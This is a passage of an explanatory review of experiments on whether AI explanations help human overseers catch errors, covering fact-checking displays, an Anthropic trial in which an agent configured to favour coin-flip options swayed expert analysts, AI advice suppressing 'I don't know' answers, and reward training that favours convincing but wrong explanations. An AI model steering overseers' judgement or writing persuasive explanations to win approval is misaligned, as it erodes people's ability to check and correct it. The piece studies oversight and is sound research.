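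ReasonDiag splits a reasoning trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify the premises of each one. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For logical steps, it translates the premises and conclusion into formulas and uses a solver program to check whether the conclusion follows. Users see a diagram of the steps and can follow an error to the later steps that depend on it. In one example, a trace gives the wrong launch year for the Hubble telescope and then subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, so checking the logic alone would not reveal the error.

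The system also marks a claim as a factual error if sources conflict or if it finds no sources. This catches more real errors but adds false alarms that users have to dismiss. In interviews, 16 people generally found the display helpful for understanding traces and locating mistakes. Interviews cannot show how many more wrong answers people would reject with the display than with the plain text, or how many right answers they would reject because of false alarms.

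### Evidence beside the explanation

People can check a factual explanation only if they already know the facts or can look them up. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers claims to assess with help from Qwen2.5, an open language model. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had based the verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim.

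Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the model was right or how certain it was. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the model more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. These findings describe what people used and found useful, not how well they decided.

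In early trials, people asked to judge whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. This nearly defeated the purpose of the study, so Warren and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and gave them five minutes per claim. The early trials suggest that people may not need the explanation if they have the evidence and enough time.

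Outside an experiment, people usually have to click a link to see the evidence, and many do not. According to Warren and colleagues, participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources still improved reliance, perhaps because people took them as a sign of quality. The researchers had checked that these sources were reliable and contained correct information. A link that does not support the answer could give the same impression of quality to someone who never opens it.

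### Why the results differ between tasks

On an LSAT question, everything a reader needs to check the explanation is on the screen, and both the question and the explanation are text. If ChatGPT wrote that an option went beyond the evidence in the passage, a student could reread both and decide whether that was true. Fok and Weld had this kind of verification in mind. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to match each sentence to shapes in a grid, which may take as much effort as looking for the rule directly. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the difference. The model also had trouble with the puzzles themselves, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were.

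The exam problems fall in between, because all the information is in the question, but a reader who has never learned to integrate cannot check the steps of an integral. That reader can still notice hesitation or a contradiction in the trace, which may be why traces seemed to help a little. For claims about Neptune or a politician, even a well-educated reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether its facts are true.

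The studies also set different tasks. Palod and colleagues' participants only had to say whether an answer was right. Cohen and colleagues' participants had to find the right answer themselves after rejecting a wrong one. Comments on every option could help them do that, but a defence of one answer could not. Lim and colleagues asked people to look for errors, which probably made them read more carefully than someone who only wants an answer.

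Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the task, the model and the style of explanation together, so they cannot say which mattered most. The probabilities also differed. The network often spread its probability over several options on the visual puzzles, while ChatGPT often stated a very high probability for a wrong answer on the LSAT questions. People could therefore learn little from ChatGPT's confidence about when it was wrong, which left more for the written explanation to add.

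The type of error also matters within a single task. A reader can catch a false premise by comparing it with the question, and a contradiction by comparing two sentences. But if the model reached a wrong answer because it overlooked something, every sentence in its explanation may be true and every step may seem to follow. Checking the text line by line will not reveal the error unless the reader independently thinks of the missing point.

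## What the experiments imply for human oversight of AI

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can check what it does and correct or stop it. An overseer may approve a program written by an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps), sign off a drafted medical report, or decide whether a company should release a model. Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students who judged a few dozen cases at most. Applying their results to overseers requires an argument:

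- Overseers judge outputs they did not produce.
- Their tools will show them reasons for those outputs.
- In experiments, reasons have often made people accept more outputs without making them much better at telling right ones from wrong ones.
- Therefore, reasons will often lead overseers to approve more outputs without catching more errors.

### How well the premises hold

Experiments disagree on how explanations affect people's acceptance of AI outputs. Highlights on beer reviews and photographs of similar dogs led people to accept more right outputs and more wrong ones. But highlighted paths through mazes helped people reject wrong answers, and ChatGPT's comments on LSAT options seemed to help too. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern across sixteen conditions with explanations. Explanations often increase acceptance more than they improve people's ability to tell right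 outputs from wrong ones, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually do.

Overseers will probably see a model's reasons, since language models can explain their answers in sentences without extra software. But overseers may also have better evidence than those reasons. For example, an engineer can run a program's tests, and an accountant can recalculate a total. The argument applies mainly to outputs that nobody can test so easily, such as a choice of statistical method.

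Overseers also sometimes help to produce the output they judge. People who work with an agent approve its plans, answer its questions and choose between the options it offers before they sign off on the result.

### An agent with a hidden preference

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested how much an AI agent can influence this kind of joint work. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the participants were 61 analysts with experience in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what). Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eleven chose to work without an agent.

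The analysts advised a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. They made four decisions, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had instructions to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

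Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, while the researchers would have expected about 50% if the agent had no influence. The share ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. We would see the overall 86% if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts ignored it in the rest, choosing its option half the time (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86).

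Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. If the coin matched their initial choice half the time, they ended up with the agent's option in about 77% of cases. Analysts who had not stated a preference must then have followed the agent more than 86% of the time. Stating a view first may offer some protection, but analysts who had a view may also have known more.

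Few analysts acknowledged the agent's influence. When asked about their choices afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% explicitly credited it. In the final survey, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. This may be because, as an essay in The Transmitter argues, an expert can notice that a particular suggestion is wrong without noticing that their overall view of the problem has shifted.

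The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was significant in a simple one-tailed test (*p* = .037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants (*p* = .069). When analysts made the final recommendation, they had numerical results to compare with a set threshold, although the agent's earlier advice could have affected those results.

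The trial measured deference to an agent, but it cannot show what the agent's explanations contributed, because no group saw the agent's preference without its arguments. Analysts might have followed the bare preference just as often. Both options were also defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and there were no wrong outputs to test whether analysts could catch errors.

It still matters for oversight that experienced people so easily adopted an AI's arbitrary preference. If several teams use models with the same preference, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered only one task and that Anthropic had deliberately configured the agents to favour an option. An ordinary agent might push less hard for one option.

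The agent may also have helped. The median analyst took 65 minutes with it and 90 without, and three of the fifty analyses done with the agent had serious errors of method, compared with six of the eleven done without it. But the analysts who chose to work alone had less experience on average, which may explain these differences.

### Giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know"

An overseer who can't judge an output should say so and pass the case to someone who can. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

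The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the two experiments in which the researchers reminded these participants of the payment rule before every question.

| Condition | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
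|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With access to AI advice, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they gave fewer right answers. Another experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

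Putting money at stake helped a little. People who could request advice then did so for 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. But they still answered far too often. When a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If the percentages in the second row refer to all six questions, people would have lost about 3 cents on average without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

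Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the drop in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not choose the questions, and someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time has good reason to use its answer. The experiments included almost no correct advice, so they cannot show whether people would have distinguished it from wrong advice. They also did not test whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

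The model had instructions to answer briefly, so people did not need a detailed explanation to abandon their doubts. A tool that shows an AI's verdict first may therefore lead overseers to pass on fewer cases, whatever reasons it gives for the verdict.

### When only one output in a hundred is wrong

In most of the experiments, the model was wrong in between a fifth and a half of cases, but a system that an organisation relies on may fail much less often. Nguyen and colleagues found that people checking bird labels rejected 22.28% of wrong labels and 9.01% of right ones when shown photographs of the predicted species, and 49.31% and 20.22% when shown photographs of five likely species. If an overseer with the same rejection rates checked 1,000 outputs, of which 10 were wrong, they would reject about 2 wrong outputs and 89 right ones with the first display, and about 5 and 200 with the second.

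| Per 1,000 outputs | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 10 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Errors missed, of 10 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 990 | 89 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The overseer catches more than twice as many errors with the improved display but still misses half of all errors. About 41 of every 42 flags are false alarms with either display. With the improved display, the overseer catches 2.7 more errors than with the simpler one and raises 111 more false alarms. If each flag took five minutes to investigate, the additional flags would take about nine and a half hours.

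As in the original test, part of the improvement comes from people being more willing to reject outputs. Someone with the simpler display who flagged 200 correct outputs would catch about four errors, only about one fewer than with the better display.

To catch nine of the ten errors with only nine false alarms, overseers would need a sensitivity of about 3.6, by the formula for *d′*. The participants who saw five species had a sensitivity of 0.82.

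This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the participants were lay people judging birds and about half the labels they saw were wrong. If errors were rare, their rates would probably change, and they might well become less suspicious. Inc. Russia reports a Drexel University professor's similar warning that after months of reliable work from an AI, employees get used to checks that rarely change the result.

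Rare errors also give people few chances to learn what an error looks like. An overseer who checks twenty outputs a day from this system, five days a week, would encounter one error a week on average. If the overseer missed half of the errors and nobody pointed them out, they would have an average of one error to learn from every two weeks.

### Training, time and teams

Overseers could do better than the participants in these experiments because they can train for the job. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that feedback may help people use explanations, so an organisation could have overseers practise on past errors and show them which ones they missed. But expertise alone is not enough, since written explanations misled doctors about chest X-rays, and the analysts in the Anthropic trial already knew causal inference.

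Overseers can also spend more time checking. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer reading source passages caught more of ChatGPT's errors than those who read its explanations. However, agents can produce work faster than people can check it. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce daily, according to Inc. Russia. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spend about 80% of their sessions waiting for human input.

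One way to save time is to check a random sample thoroughly. An overseer who examined 100 of the 1,000 outputs would find one of the ten errors on average. Over time, this would give a good estimate of how often the system fails, but it would miss most of the errors.

A second reviewer can help if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose two people check the 1,000 outputs with the improved bird display and their judgements are independent. If one flag is enough to stop an output, they catch 7.4 errors and stop 360 correct outputs. If both must flag it, they catch 2.4 errors and stop about 40 correct outputs, so 5.7% of the stopped outputs are errors, compared with 2.4% for one reviewer. Real reviewers would gain less, because two people who see the same misleading explanation are likely to make the same mistake.

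### Tools that look inside the model

Most explanations in these experiments described why a model gave a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the computations inside a network. It could give overseers information they cannot get from reading the output, such as whether a model has learned something harmful.

Guo and colleagues applied their three measures of an explanation's value to a tool of this kind, a sparse autoencoder. It breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers trained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. The task was to say whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. The researchers compared displays of the one to five most important features.

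An ideal reasoner gained from having up to three features but almost nothing from a fourth or fifth. With three, the explanation alone provided about 96% of the most anyone could gain on this task (the theoretic value). The screen therefore showed almost all the information needed for the decision.

The actual gains were much smaller. One or two features did not clearly improve accuracy, while three, four and five features raised it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. Accuracy kept rising even after additional features stopped adding information, perhaps because they made the same evidence easier to notice. Guo and colleagues conclude that users could get more out of the tool, for example with training.

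In this demonstration, the researchers prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B, to stand in for human decision-makers, so the gains of up to four points are weak evidence of what a human auditor would achieve. The demonstration shows how to judge an interpretability tool by whether it improves decisions. It also distinguishes a tool that lacks the necessary information from one whose users fail to extract it, as Chen and colleagues did with their simulated users.

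Unlike in the hardest tests with planted faults, participants in this task were also told what problem the model might have. A tool that helps people judge whether a model learned from toxic comments may not help them judge whether anything at all is wrong with it.

### Models that know more or learn to sound right

Oversight gets harder as models become more capable than the people who check them. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions with 99% accuracy and the overseer, working alone, is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 206 of every 1,000 questions, and the model will be right on 198 of those. An overseer who always trusted their own answer would fix eight errors and introduce 198, while one who always deferred to the model would fix none.

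To do better, the overseer must be able to recognise those eight cases. An explanation is less likely to help with this if the overseer knows too little to check it, as was true of many of the students who judged exam answers for Palod and colleagues.

Training can make explanations less useful as evidence. Developers often have people compare a language model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong answers with plain explanations and 60% of wrong answers with confident, polished ones. Training on those ratings rewards the confident style, even though that style makes none of the answers right. Park and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning, which suggests how this could happen.

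Selection could have a similar effect without such training. If developers fix the errors that reviewers notice, the remaining errors will tend to be those whose explanations reviewers found convincing. An explanation method that helped reviewers catch many errors in its first test might therefore help them catch fewer later, even if their skills had not changed.

LIME and saliency maps compute their output by a fixed method and were not trained to win participants' approval. Experiments with these methods could therefore make explanations look safer than they would be after training on human approval. This is a concern about whether the experimental results transfer, not a measured result. Developers could also train models to write explanations that help people find errors, but the ratings would then have to reward finding errors rather than approving answers.

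### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its outputs too much;
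- interpret its outputs correctly, with the help of the interpretation tools available;
- disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Article also generally requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

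Displaying an explanation does not show that an overseer can interpret an output correctly. Warning people about overreliance may not be enough either, since the analysts in the Anthropic trial who thought the recommendation was mainly their own had followed the agent about as much as the others. An organisation can test whether overseers have these abilities.

### What a tool should show in a human test

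Before running the test, the organisation can check, as Guo and colleagues advise, whether overseers working without the tool already use most of the available information. The test needs random assignment and a prediction-only baseline, and both groups should see the model's confidence and any other evidence they would have at work. Participants should be people who will do the job, with the training and time they will have in practice. They should be able to decline to judge a case when they cannot tell whether the output is right, and the researchers should record how often they do so for right and wrong outputs.

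The errors should come from the model that people will oversee, and should include errors with convincing explanations. Planted errors can cover kinds of failure that are rare or have not happened yet, but they may be easier to spot than real ones.

Testing this at real error rates requires many judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors people catch, each group would need to judge about 385 wrong outputs. The number would be higher in practice because judgements by the same person are similar. If 1% of outputs were wrong, each group would have to make at least 38,500 judgements in total. Researchers can include more errors in the main test to measure how well people tell wrong outputs from correct ones, then run a longer trial with few errors to see whether people stay alert.

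Suppose that *W* outputs are wrong and *R* are right at the real error rate. Let Δ*d* be the rise in the error detection rate with the tool, and Δ*f* the rise in the share of right outputs that people reject. If a missed error costs *L*, a false alarm costs *k* and the additional time spent using the tool costs *T*, the tool is worth using when

*W* · Δ*d* · *L* > *R* · Δ*f* · *k* + *T*

In the illustration with 1,000 outputs, a missed error would have to be at least 41 times as harmful as a false alarm for the better bird display to be worth using, even if it took no additional time. That might be true of a missed cancer, but probably not of a mislabelled photograph in a birdwatching app.

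The organisation should decide what result would be good enough before it sees the data. It should also compare the tool with other uses of the same working hours, such as a second reviewer or a thorough check of a random sample. When developers retrain the model or change how it writes explanations, they should repeat the test, because people who could catch the old model's errors may miss the new one's.
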